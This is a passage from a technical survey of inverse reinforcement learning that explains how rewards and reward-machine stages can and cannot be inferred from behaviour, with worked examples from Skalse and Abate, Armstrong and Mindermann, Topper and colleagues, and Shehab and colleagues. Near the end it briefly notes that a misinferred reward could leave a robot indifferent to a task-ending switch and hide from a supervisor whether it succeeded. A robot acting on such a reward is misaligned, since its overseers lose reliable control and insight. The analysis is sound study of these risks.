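| Entering, with charges for staying and leaving | 0 | 3 | −1 | −4 |

All four reward functions produce the same policy. In the last row, every action in the dining room gives the host a negative reward, but she usually stays there because the reward for leaving is even lower.

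*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a similar result for Boltzmann-rational people. When β is known, a person's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the entropy-based result to more general state and action spaces. In this version, rewards can also change arbitrarily in situations that the agent's behaviour reaches with probability zero.

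### What a second setting adds

The formula leaves v free because the host's choices depend on what she gets now combined with what she expects later. Observing her when the future counts differently can separate the two. The table below gives the probability that she chooses the dining room under each of the four rewards. In the middle column, she is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the last column, she has one step left before a deadline and gets nothing afterwards.

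| What earns a reward | Discount 0.5 | Discount 0.9 | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a step in the dining room | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Starting a step in the dining room | 73% | 86% | 50% |
| Entering, with a fine for leaving | 73% | 55% | 88% |
| Entering, with charges for staying and leaving | 73% | 35% | 95% |

Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, can identify the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of potentials. The reward remains ambiguous if some potential-based shaping in one environment changes the rewards in exactly the same way as some potential-based shaping in the other. The agent must also have the same reward function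 in both settings, and the observer must know both discount factors.

Small differences in predicted behaviour identify the reward only in principle. If the second discount factor were 0.51, the first and last rewards in the table would predict 73.1 and 72.3 per cent. The observer would need about 13,000 choices for this gap to reach two standard errors, which is almost certainly more than the data would contain.

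If a task has a deadline, an observer can identify the reward without a second environment, because the future matters less as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues require that the reward stays the same over time, that the observer knows the value of the final state, and that the available actions lead to varied enough paths. A task with a fixed cycle of stages doesn't meet the last requirement. If a cook must always prepare, serve and clear in rotation, the observer can add c to the reward for preparing and subtract c/γ from the reward for serving. The two changes cancel out no matter what the cook does within each stage.

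### Is the reward for the stage or for the goal?

The same ambiguity affects rewards with stages, such as those in the reward machine for the dinner table. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and give the stage "wiped" a potential of 0.5 and every other stage a potential of zero. The shaped machine then has these rewards:

| Event | Original | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the bare table | 0 | 0.45 |
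| Waiting after wiping | 0 | −0.05 |
| Laying the plate after wiping | 1 | 0.50 |
| Laying the plate without wiping | 0 | 0 |

Wiping and then laying the plate is worth 0.9 in total under both machines. The machines are policy-equivalent, meaning they lead to the same observable policy in a given environment. In the original machine, wiping matters only because it has to be done before the plate is laid, while the shaped version makes wiping look almost as important as laying the plate.

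A designer could rule out the shaped version by requiring that waiting earns zero, as it normally does in Zhou and Li's machines. That requirement, rather than the demonstrations, would then give the observer a reason to choose the original.

A Bayesian observer faces the same limit. For any two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If both give the data the same probability, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds stay equal to the prior odds. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.6 for the original machine, 0.2 for the shaped one and 0.2 for "either order will do". Observing enough evenings can eliminate the last possibility, which leaves 0.75 for the original and 0.25 for the shaped version, and further evenings would not change either figure.

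The prior can also select a reward function that nobody had in mind. In the two-room example, suppose the observer gives the four rewards independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variance. Even if she knows the policy perfectly, the most probable rewards are −0.6 for staying in the kitchen, 0.2 for leaving it, 0.6 for staying in the dining room and −0.2 for leaving it. This is the set of values closest to zero that fits the policy. A prior that favours a single reward at the end of each stage may describe human goals better, but the observer cannot confirm this from behaviour in this one setting.

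### Using the reward somewhere else

These ambiguities are mostly harmless in the environment where the observer learned the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person is Boltzmann-rational, every reward that fits her behaviour ranks all policies in that environment in the same order, so a robot can maximise any of them and get the same result. If the observer sees only which actions are optimal, the rewards that fit have the same optimal policies but can rank the others differently.

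The choice of reward can matter as soon as the environment changes. Suppose a robot learns from the two-room host and then moves to a home where the door has no handle on the kitchen side, so pushing it from there does nothing. With the first reward in the table, the robot stays in the dining room. With the last, it goes to the kitchen and pushes the door forever. Leaving the dining room gives a reward of −4 and each push then gives 3, for a discounted total of −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1, while staying gives −1 per step, for a discounted total of −2.

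This would not happen if the reward of 3 were for entering the dining room instead of for pushing the door. In the first home, the two always happened together, so the host's behaviour could not show which one earned the reward. The following table shows which changes to a reward can alter the best policy in a new setting, assuming an endless process:

| Change to the reward | Same environment | New transition probabilities | New discount factor |
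|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Multiply by a positive number | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Potential shaping | Safe | Safe if the reward depends on the actual outcome | Can alter it |
| Move reward between an action's outcomes | Safe | Can alter it | Safe |

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which action is best when the robot serves only one person. But if the robot adds a host's reward to a guest's, doubling the host's reward gives her preferences twice the weight.

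Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some rewards that fit the old behaviour are at distance 1 from each other in the new environment. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions make no difference to what happens next.

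These results concern the worst case, which can require very large rewards that almost cancel. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, and one reward function adds 1,000 to the first outcome and subtracts 1,000 from the second. The action's expected reward stays the same, but if the probabilities shift to 51 and 49 per cent, it rises by 20, which may be enough to reverse a preference. A prior that makes such extreme values unlikely reduces the danger, though it can't help the observer decide whether pushing the door or entering the room earned the reward.

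More varied data can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that rewards the observer has not fully identified can still transfer to new environments. The proof requires training environments whose transition matrices are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

### Does she want it, or is it a mistake?

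So far, the observer has known how the person turns her goals into actions. An observer who has to infer this too can make much larger errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a planner p and a reward R. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

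For any reward at all, some planner fits. Three pairs are especially simple to construct. Applied to a host who wipes the table and then lays the plate, they are:

- She wants nothing and does this whatever her reward is.
- She looks only at the immediate reward, and each action she takes is the one she likes best at that moment.
- She dislikes exactly those actions, and always chooses the one with the lowest immediate reward.

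A robot that accepted the last explanation would try to stop her from laying the table. Potential shaping is much less harmful, because the same behaviour is still optimal under the shaped reward in the original environment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if every reward is possible, then whatever the robot does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

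An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") produces the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
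2. Given the policy, another short instruction produces each of the three pairs above.
3. Each of those pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

A similar argument applies to a reasonable account of the host's goals and mistakes. If we reverse the sign of her reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it, the policy stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols. Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the reasonable account to one in which she wants the exact opposite. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

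#### How strong is the argument?

The proof depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a very short description and all others have long ones. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which the instructions above are short.

Even then, the proof shows only that the strange pairs are close to the simplest. If "slightly more complex" means up to 10 extra bits, and each bit halves the prior probability, a strange pair could be about 1,000 times less probable than the simplest one. Simplicity favours the strange pairs only if the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but do not prove it.

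They support it by arguing that dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes takes information that the behaviour does not contain. For example, people from different cultures explain the same act differently, and people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational. But the process that produces the behaviour may still divide simply into a planner and a reward. The simplest way to describe a chess program's moves is through the rules of chess, its goal and its search method, because a list of its replies to every position would be enormous. If people are like the chess program in this respect, the shortest description of their policy already contains a real planner and a real reward. The strange pairs would then need a few instructions added to that description, so simplicity would slightly favour the reasonable pair.

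This objection weakens the conjecture, but the sign-reversed pair is still almost as simple as the original. More observations of the same person would not favour the original any further, since both pairs predict the same behaviour.

Observing many people rules out only some explanations of their behaviour. If ten people share a planner but behave differently, the planner cannot be a fixed habit that ignores the reward. It could still be one that considers only the immediate reward, in which case all ten like exactly what they do, or one that always chooses what the person likes least.

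#### Assumptions and other evidence

In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

so the observer needs a prior over planners before she can learn anything about rewards. Every method for inferring rewards from behaviour alone assumes one, at least implicitly. Ordinary Bayesian IRL puts all the probability on Boltzmann-rational choice, and Cundy and Filan's method puts it on planners who use options. The extra assumptions that Rohin Shah and colleagues needed serve the same purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative". They argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

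Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help distinguish between objectives. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob bets as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same action. If an observer could see that Alice's decision used the probabilities of the cards and not Bob's behaviour, the first explanation would be more plausible. To see this in a human brain, though, the observer would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

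We could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards. If she always calls when she would win and folds when she would lose, most people would conclude that she wants money, but they would still be assuming that she is trying to get what she wants.

### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Since any model of human choice is only approximate, Skalse and Abate examine which mistakes in the model still lead to a useful reward. For an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, their main results are:

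| What the observer gets wrong | What she can still recover |
|---|---|
| The value of β | The correct ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the most likely in every state | The correct optimal policies |
| The discount factor | No guarantee, however small the error |
| The transition probabilities | No guarantee, however small the error |
| The observed action probabilities, by a small amount | No guarantee |

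The second row allows for many kinds of imperfect behaviour, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally. But it does not cover Cundy and Filan's taxi driver if she usually takes a detour, because her most likely action is then not the best one. Skalse and Abate find no kind of mistake that is tolerable when the observer assumes perfectly optimal behaviour.

A small error can still be harmless in the last three rows, even though they carry no guarantee. In the two-room example, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.51 reverses the host's preference only under rewards as extreme as 51 for entering the dining room and −100 for leaving it. The proof for small errors in the observed probabilities relies on people who hardly care about the outcome. If a host chooses one room 50.1 per cent of the time, a measurement error of 0.2 percentage points can reverse her apparent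 preference. Skalse and Abate consider such weak preferences unlikely and suggest excluding them.

Their theorems therefore show how badly inference can fail but not how often it does. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

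## Can the stages of a task be recovered from actions alone?

The original and shaped dinner machines had the same stages and differed only in their reward values. Zhou and Li's program also starts from stages that a person has drawn. An observer without such a diagram sees only where someone goes and what she does there. If she turns left at a junction in the morning and right in the afternoon, she may have reached a new stage of her task, and the observer has to work out what the stages are.

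### A posterior over machines

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) applies Bayesian IRL to whole reward machines. The observer knows the environment and a labelling function that gives each state one label, such as "coffee" or "office". A candidate machine is two tables, each with a row for every stage and a column for every label. One table gives the next stage, and the other gives the reward, chosen from a short list of values the observer already knows. With three stages, three labels and two possible rewards, each of the nine stage-label pairs has 3 × 2 = 6 possible combinations of next stage and reward, so there are 6⁹, or about 10 million, machines.

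Each entry in the demonstration records a state, the labels the person has met so far and the action she took. For every candidate machine R, the program runs the labels through R to find the stage she would be in if R were correct. It then treats the pair of state and stage as a single state and computes the likelihood P(D | R) as in ordinary Bayesian IRL.

In an invented example, a corridor has three squares, with a coffee machine on the left and an office on the right. A worker starts in the middle, moves one square left, then two squares right. Under the goal "coffee, then office", reaching the office gives a reward of 1 only if she has already been to the coffee machine. Under the goal "office", reaching it always gives a reward of 1. The task ends when she receives the reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

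Only her first move distinguishes the two goals. Going left is worth 0.81 under either goal. Going right is worth 1 under "office" but only 0.66 under "coffee, then office", because she would have to come back. With β = 5, her trip favours "coffee, then office" by about 2.5 to 1. With β = 50, the value that Topper and colleagues used in all their tests, the ratio is about 13,000 to 1.

### Searching for the best machine

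Ramachandran and Amir average their samples to get an estimate of the reward, but averaging machines makes no sense. The stages have arbitrary numbers, so the average of "go to stage 1" and "go to stage 3" is not "go to stage 2". Topper and colleagues look for the single most probable machine instead. They use simulated annealing, a random walk that accepts almost any change at first and gradually becomes more selective. The program moves from machine R₁ to machine R₂ with probability

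min(1, [P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) × P(R₂) / P(R₁)),

where the temperature T falls during the search. In the corridor example with β = 50 and equal priors, a move from the better machine to the worse one has a probability of about 1 in 13,000 at T = 1. At T = 100 the probability is 91 per cent, so the search can leave a good machine to look for a better one. The temperature affects only the likelihood. Without this change to the usual rule, the extreme likelihood ratios would make the prior irrelevant.

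Under the prior, each cell has a 3/4 probability of giving no reward and a 3/5 probability of keeping the machine in the same stage. With three stages and two possible rewards, a cell that does both is nine times as probable as one that gives a reward and moves to a particular new stage. In early experiments, the program changed one entry at a time and got stuck, because improving a machine often requires several changes at once. It now changes each entry independently, with a probability that starts at 0.5 and falls to 1/12 or 1/16.

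The temperature also affects the final answer. The program returns the machine with the best score at the lowest temperature, which was between 50 and 300 in the tests. A temperature of 200 raises the likelihood to the power 1/200, which is equivalent to counting every 200 identical observations as one. In the first test below, 25,000 recorded steps therefore counted as 125, and the chosen machine was not necessarily the most probable one under the original likelihood.

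Topper and colleagues tested the method in three small grid worlds with simulated experts. They gave the program the correct number of stages, ran the search three times for each world and kept the machine with the highest score. They then trained an agent on that machine and measured its average true reward:

| Task | Expert's reward | New agent's reward | Error in the inferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|
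| Recharge while avoiding lava, and dry off first if wet | 1.0 | 1.0 | Also pays for recharging while wet |
| Bring coffee to the office without touching decorations | 0.55 | 0.68 | None |
| The same, with strong coffee worth 2 and weak coffee worth 1 | 1.37 | 2.0 | One wrong transition after touching a decoration |

The new agent could do better than the expert because it did not make the expert's random mistakes. But a high score does not show that the machine is correct. In the recharging task, the best route had no water on it, so the agent never had to decide whether to recharge while wet. If the same machine controlled a robot in a building with a puddle on the shortest route, the robot could walk through the puddle and recharge without drying off. The expert had rarely been in that situation, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about it.

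The favourable comparison with an existing method in the paper's abstract is based on an estimate of running time. The existing method, by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, has to compare every pair of candidate rules before it starts. This was practical with 930 candidates, but millions of candidate machines would make trillions of pairs. Topper and colleagues estimate that comparing them would take weeks or months, so they did not compare the accuracy of the two methods.

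### What a change in behaviour proves

The annealing search returns one machine and does not identify which others fit equally well. Shehab and colleagues start by asking which machines are consistent with the agent's behaviour, assuming the observer knows that behaviour exactly.

The agent chooses actions according to its state s and stage u. The observer cannot see u, but can see σ, the sequence of labels so far. The agent's behaviour can therefore be written as a policy that depends on this history:

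π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ(σ)),

where δ(σ) is the stage that the true machine reaches after σ. The observer can think of the left-hand side as a table with an entry for every state and every history that can lead to it. In the corridor, the middle square has one entry for a worker who has not yet been to the coffee machine, who usually goes left, and another for a worker who has, who usually goes right.

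Two machines are policy-equivalent if optimal behaviour, as Cao and colleagues define it, produces the same table for both. Examples include machines that differ only by potential shaping and machines that differ only in a stage that nobody can reach in this environment.

The method relies on a short lemma. If two histories end in the same state but the agent's action probabilities then differ, the histories must lead to different stages, because the policy depends only on the state and the stage. The converse does not hold, because an agent can behave identically in two different stages.

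### Finding the stages with a logic solver

Each pair of histories that meets the lemma's condition is a constraint on the machine. Shehab and colleagues turn these constraints into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can take values that make a list of conditions true. The variable b_ikj is true if label k moves the machine from stage i to stage j. There are two kinds of condition:

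- For each stage i and label k, exactly one b_ikj is true, so every label leads to exactly one next stage.
- For each pair of histories with different behaviour, following the two sequences of labels from the starting stage must lead to different stages.

The program first tries to satisfy these conditions with one stage, then with two, and so on until it succeeds. In the corridor, one stage is not enough, because the worker's behaviour in the middle square changes after she visits the coffee machine. The program merges two histories into the same stage only because it looks for the machine with the fewest stages that satisfies the conditions, and it never treats identical behaviour as proof that the histories lead to the same stage.

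Once the program has the stages, it uses an ordinary IRL method to find reward values that make the observed policy optimal. Unlike finding the stages, this step requires the environment's transition probabilities and the assumption that the agent is optimal. The program can therefore recover the stages of a worker's task even if she plans badly, as long as her choices depend only on her state and stage and she behaves differently from one stage to the next.

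However, behaviour can differ even when the goal is the same. Cundy and Filan's taxi driver might turn left at a junction because she is partway through a familiar route, when she would otherwise turn right. If the labels show which way she came, the program could represent her habit as a stage of her goal. The lemma shows that she must be remembering something, but not whether that memory is part of her reward or of how she plans.

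### Why a finite history is enough

Histories can be any length, so the observer needs to know when longer ones stop adding evidence. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to |S| × u² labels are sufficient, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of stages. If the observer knows the policy for all histories up to that length, the program returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

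The proof works by removing loops. Suppose a candidate machine satisfies all the constraints from histories of up to |S| × u² labels but fails on a longer pair of histories. Both end in the same state, and the agent behaves differently after each, but the candidate assigns them the same stage.

We can run the true machine and the candidate side by side as the agent moves. Each step has a combination of the agent's state, the true stage and the candidate's stage. There are at most |S| × u × u such combinations, so a longer history must visit one of them twice. We can cut out the loop between the two visits without changing the history's final combination.

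We can repeat this for both histories until neither has more than |S| × u² labels. The agent still behaves differently after the two shortened histories, because their final state and true stages have not changed. The candidate still gives them the same stage. But the program has already checked every pair up to this length and would have rejected the candidate, so no such candidate can exist.

The limit u appears twice because the loop has to return both machines to their earlier stages at the same time. If we removed a loop that returned only the true machine to its earlier stage, the candidate might end in a different stage and there would be no contradiction.

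### Patrolling four rooms

In the patrol task, the four rooms A, B, C and D have 16 squares in total. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it completes a round. It occasionally slips into a neighbouring square.

Suppose the robot has visited room A and is now in room B. It needs to reach C next. If it has instead visited A, B and C and returned to the same square of B, it needs to reach D next. Its action probabilities in that square differ between the two cases, so the histories AB and ABCB must lead to different stages.

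With 16 states and at most four stages, the theorem gives a depth of 16 × 4² = 256. In practice, histories of up to six labels were enough. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, ways to fill in the transitions of a machine with four stages and four labels. Only six satisfied all the constraints, and all six were the true machine with its stages renamed. The starting stage has a fixed name, and the other three names can be assigned in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways.

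The observer can tell that depth six was enough without continuing to depth 256. The true machine satisfies the constraints at every depth, so it is always among the solutions. If all the solutions are the same machine under different names, that machine must be the true one. This reasoning holds only if the true machine has at most four stages.

Shehab and colleagues also used an optional assumption that the time spent at one label does not matter, so that AAABC counts as ABC. This reduced the number of constraints from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 to 0.8 seconds. The assumption suits a patrol but would rule out a task such as "stay in room A for exactly three steps".

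The layout of the environment also affects the depth. In another version, a hallway separated the rooms, so the shortest history leading to the last stage grew from ABC to A, hallway, B, hallway, C. The program then needed histories of up to nine labels, even though this grid had only nine squares and the theorem's bound was lower, at 144.

### When success and failure look the same

The next tests used three coloured blocks, which can be arranged on three piles in 60 ways. In the first test, the robot had to build three particular stacks in order. With a limit of three stages and a depth of nine, the program found the true machine in two versions, which differ only in how the stages are named.

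In the second test, the robot had to build one stack and then another without building a forbidden one. If it succeeded, it received a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it built the forbidden stack, it received 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, its actions no longer affected its rewards, so it moved the blocks at random.

The true machine has four stages, but success and failure produce the same behaviour. The results depended on how many stages the program allowed:

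| Limit on stages | Bound from the theorem | Depth used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 540 | 8 | One machine, apart from renaming, with a single final stage |
| 4 | 960 | 8 | More than 1,000 solutions |

Shehab and colleagues take the second result as a sign that recovering a unique four-stage machine requires longer histories. But longer histories could not separate the two endings, because the robot behaves the same way forever in both. The following argument, which is not in the paper, shows why the three-stage machine fits histories of any length.

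With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A machine could instead give a reward of 100 on success, 0.2 for the forbidden stack and nothing afterwards. Every earlier choice would have the same value as before, so the robot would behave the same way. This is potential shaping, and it makes the two final stages identical, so the machine can merge them. If the program allows a fourth stage, that stage can be unreachable or can divide the ending arbitrarily, which alone produces many solutions at any depth.

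A robot trained with the merged machine still learns to avoid the forbidden stack, because success brings a much larger reward. But the machine is in the same stage after "first stack, second stack" as after "first stack, forbidden stack, second stack", although only the first sequence completes the task. A supervisor who checked only the current stage therefore could not tell whether the robot had succeeded.

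The merger could also affect how a robot behaves in a new environment. Suppose another workshop has a switch that ends the task. Under the original machine, a robot that has succeeded should leave the switch alone, because every further step earns a reward of 1. Under the merged machine, further steps earn no reward, so the reward gives the robot no reason to avoid the switch.

### Recordings instead of an exact policy

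The theorem assumes that the labels are correct and that the observer knows the agent's exact action probabilities after every possible history up to the required depth, including histories the agent would rarely produce. Real recordings provide only the frequencies of observed actions. Two sets of frequencies will almost always differ slightly by chance, so a program that treated every difference as real would report stages that don't exist.

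For this case, Shehab and colleagues use a statistical test. A pair of histories becomes a constraint only if sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the observed frequencies. Some constraints will still be false, and even one can make the SAT problem unsolvable. The program therefore switches to a variant, weighted MAX-SAT. The machine must still have exactly one next stage for every label, but it only has to satisfy as many of the constraints from behaviour as possible.

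A test of this used a million recordings of a simulated robot arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. With the error probability for each comparison set at 0.001, the program produced 1,472 constraints, of which 1.9 per cent, or about 28, were false. False constraints can appear even with a strict threshold because the program makes a very large number of comparisons.

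The original SAT problem had no solution, but MAX-SAT found two machines, counting those that differ only by renaming as one. The program found the same two after the team used the true machine to remove the false constraints. The remaining ambiguity was therefore due to missing evidence in the recordings, not errors in the test. The team had trained the arm using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with rewards for approaching the current target, so the arm did not follow the exact optimal policy that the theorem assumes.

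#### The thirsty mice again

Shehab and colleagues also analysed the behaviour of the water-restricted mice that Zhu and colleagues studied in a maze. Zhu and colleagues' model could switch between intentions anywhere in the maze, whereas a reward machine can switch only when the mouse meets a label. The labels here were "water", "home" and "anywhere else".

From 200 recordings of 22 steps each, the program found a single machine with two stages. It fits the behaviour of mice that first head for the water and then explore or go home after drinking, so it links drinking to a change of goals, which the earlier model did not.

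But the team allowed at most two stages, which left few alternatives. If the time spent at a label does not matter, only 19 machines with three labels can reach both stages. The recordings favoured one of the 19, but this doesn't show that two stages are enough to describe a mouse's goals. These labels also can't express a stage such as "tired", which might begin after a certain time rather than at a particular place.

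### Learning the labels as well

The labels carry a lot of information because they mark which places might matter. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, do not assume that the labels are given. The program receives only the sequence of states and has to work out which states share a label and how the labels move the machine between stages.

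The same lemma applies, with sequences of states in place of sequences of labels. The SAT problem has extra variables that assign each state to one label. The proof by removing loops still works, and a depth of |S| × u² is again sufficient.

On the patrol task, histories of up to nine states left 36 solutions, which differed only in how they named the stages and labels. There are six ways to name the stages and, once the first label is fixed, six ways to name the labels. The program grouped the 16 squares into the correct four rooms. It could not identify one room as an office and another as a kitchen, but the task depends only on the grouping. In a warehouse task, it also found separate groups for the pickup point, the drop-off point and a danger zone.

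The drawback is the number of histories, which reached about 382,000 at depth nine in the patrol task. These produced 414 million constraints, which would take nearly 25 gigabytes to store. The team therefore added a method for choosing which histories to examine. It starts with a list of machines that fit the shorter histories, then looks for a pair of longer histories that about half of these machines send to the same stage and the rest send to different stages. If the agent behaves differently after the two histories, that constraint eliminates the machines that send both to the same stage, about half of the list.

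With this method, the program used only 292,000 constraints and took about half as long, even though it examined histories of up to 13 states. In its better setting, it left only the correct solutions in 29 of 30 trials. When the program chose pairs at random, an average of 378 solutions remained at the same depth.

Answering each of these queries requires the agent's exact action probabilities after a particular history. A simulation can supply them, but a person would have to repeat the same sequence of moves many times, each time choosing her next action as she naturally would. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from recordings, as in their earlier work, and list robustness to limited data as an open question for this version.

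### Asking whether the task is complete

Better-chosen histories cannot separate policy-equivalent machines, because the observer still sees only behaviour. An observer who can ask about the goal itself has more information. Topper and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Memarian and colleagues in which a teacher tells the program whether a sequence of events achieves the goal. The program uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata from the answers to two kinds of question: whether the automaton should accept a given sequence, and whether a proposed automaton is correct.

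In the block-stacking task, a teacher would accept "first stack, second stack" and reject "first stack, forbidden stack, second stack". The two histories would then have to lead to different stages, even though the robot behaves the same way after both. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the teacher's answers are evidence about the reward, not the policy.

After learning the automaton, Memarian and colleagues' program uses IRL to infer a reward for each combination of state and stage. The teacher only says whether a sequence achieves the goal, so her answers do not rank the sequences she accepts. In the coffee task, the teacher would accept both strong and weak coffee, and the program would have to infer the worker's preference for strong coffee from the worker's choices.

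## How much data do these methods need?

The tests described so far used anywhere from one demonstration to a million. Most of the difference comes from how much of the task a person specified in advance.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the program learns | Demonstrations used | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li | Stages, events, counters, constraints on rewards | Reward values, such as the eight in KeyCorridor | 10, or as few as 1 | Return of an agent trained on the machine |
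| Chou and colleagues | Model of the robot's motion, cost function | One formula | 2 | Whether the formula had the full order |
| Cundy and Filan | Environment, most of the reward, a short list of possible skills | Which cells are free to enter | 5 trips | Probability given to the true reward |
| Ankit Shah and colleagues | Propositions, possible subtasks, template | Distribution over formulas | Up to 71 dinner tables | Share of clauses that match the true formula |
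| Topper and colleagues | Environment, labels, number of stages, possible reward values | Whole reward machine | 25,000 recorded steps in one test | True reward earned by a new agent |
| Shehab and colleagues | Labels, limit on the number of stages | Stages | Exact policy for histories of 6 to 9 labels, or a million recordings of a robot arm | Which machines fit the behaviour |

Zhou and Li's program needed just one demonstration because it had only a few parameters left to learn. But without the designer's constraints, it failed on the two harder tasks even with ten demonstrations. It also got data from the agent, collecting new recordings in every round of training.

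GAIL scored close to zero in Zhou and Li's mazes with ten demonstrations, though they point out that learning from so few examples is not unusual and that GAIL has done it in some control tasks. The mazes place the objects and doors at random each time, so a demonstration shows the route through only one layout, and the agent has to work out which events matter in the next. The designer had already given Zhou and Li's program the events that matter.

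The robot arm is at the other extreme. Its observer had to discover the stages by comparing behaviour after different histories, and any particular long history is rare. Suppose an agent is equally likely to produce any of three labels at each step. A given sequence of six labels then appears on average once in 729 recordings, and a given sequence of nine once in 19,683. Seeing each sequence 100 times would take about 73,000 recordings for six labels and two million for nine. Shehab and colleagues prove how long the histories must be, but leave the number of recordings to future work.

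### Variety counts for more than number

Suppose a task has five subtasks and no required order. Pairing each subtask with each of the other four gives 20 possible rules of the form "x before y", all of them false. The following calculation, which is not in the papers, shows how many of these rules would hold in every demonstration in a set.

If people choose the order at random, each demonstration satisfies any given rule with probability one half, so the expected number of rules that all n demonstrations satisfy is 20/2ⁿ.

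A shared habit goes unbroken for many more demonstrations. In the dinner-table recordings, only four of 71 demonstrations broke the rule "fork before spoon". At that rate, the probability that n demonstrations all follow the habit is (67/71)ⁿ, or about 0.94ⁿ.

| Demonstrations | Expected survivors among 20 random rules | Probability that the habit survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
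| 10 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.31 |
| 50 | Almost none | 0.06 |

Ten demonstrations rule out nearly all the coincidences but, more often than not, fail to rule out the habit. With clause counting, a rule that is consistent with all ten demonstrations also gains a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, in its favour.

The calculation treats demonstrations as independent, which is optimistic when the same people give several each. Suppose each person always uses the same favourite order. One person's demonstrations would then rule out only 10 of the 20 false rules, whether she gave one or 70. One demonstration each from six people with unrelated favourite orders would leave an average of 20/2⁶, or about 0.3, false rules. The number of people may therefore matter more than the number of demonstrations in a dataset like Ankit Shah and colleagues', whose 71 demonstrations came from six participants.

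A demonstrator who varies the order on purpose can do better still. Two recordings would be enough to break every false ordering rule for the eight-piece dinner table:

1. Fork, knife, spoon, glass, mug, dinner plate, appetiser plate, bowl.
2. Dinner plate, appetiser plate, bowl, mug, glass, spoon, knife, fork.

Only the pairs within the stack of dinner plate, appetiser plate and bowl are placed in the same order in both recordings, and these are the pairs whose order matters. Repetition still adds evidence for the true rules. Three pieces can be placed in six orders, so two recordings favour a compulsory order over random choice by only 6² = 36 to 1. But to choose recordings this different, the demonstrator has to know the rules and understand what the learner needs to see.

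### What the theory guarantees

Theorists usually ask how much data would guarantee a good answer in the worst case. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a program that tries to find every reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, so it doesn't have to choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well.

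The program can pick any state, action and time step, and the environment returns a next state. It succeeds if every reward function in its set is close to one in the true set, and the other way round. Metelli and colleagues prove that, in some environments, the average number of samples it needs is at least

(1/512) × (H²SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5).

- S is the number of states and A the number of actions.
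- H is the number of time steps in one run of the task.
- ε is the largest acceptable error in any single reward, where rewards lie between −1 and 1.
- δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and log is the natural logarithm.

This version applies when the transition probabilities stay the same throughout a run. If they can change from step to step, H² becomes H³ and 512 becomes 1,024.

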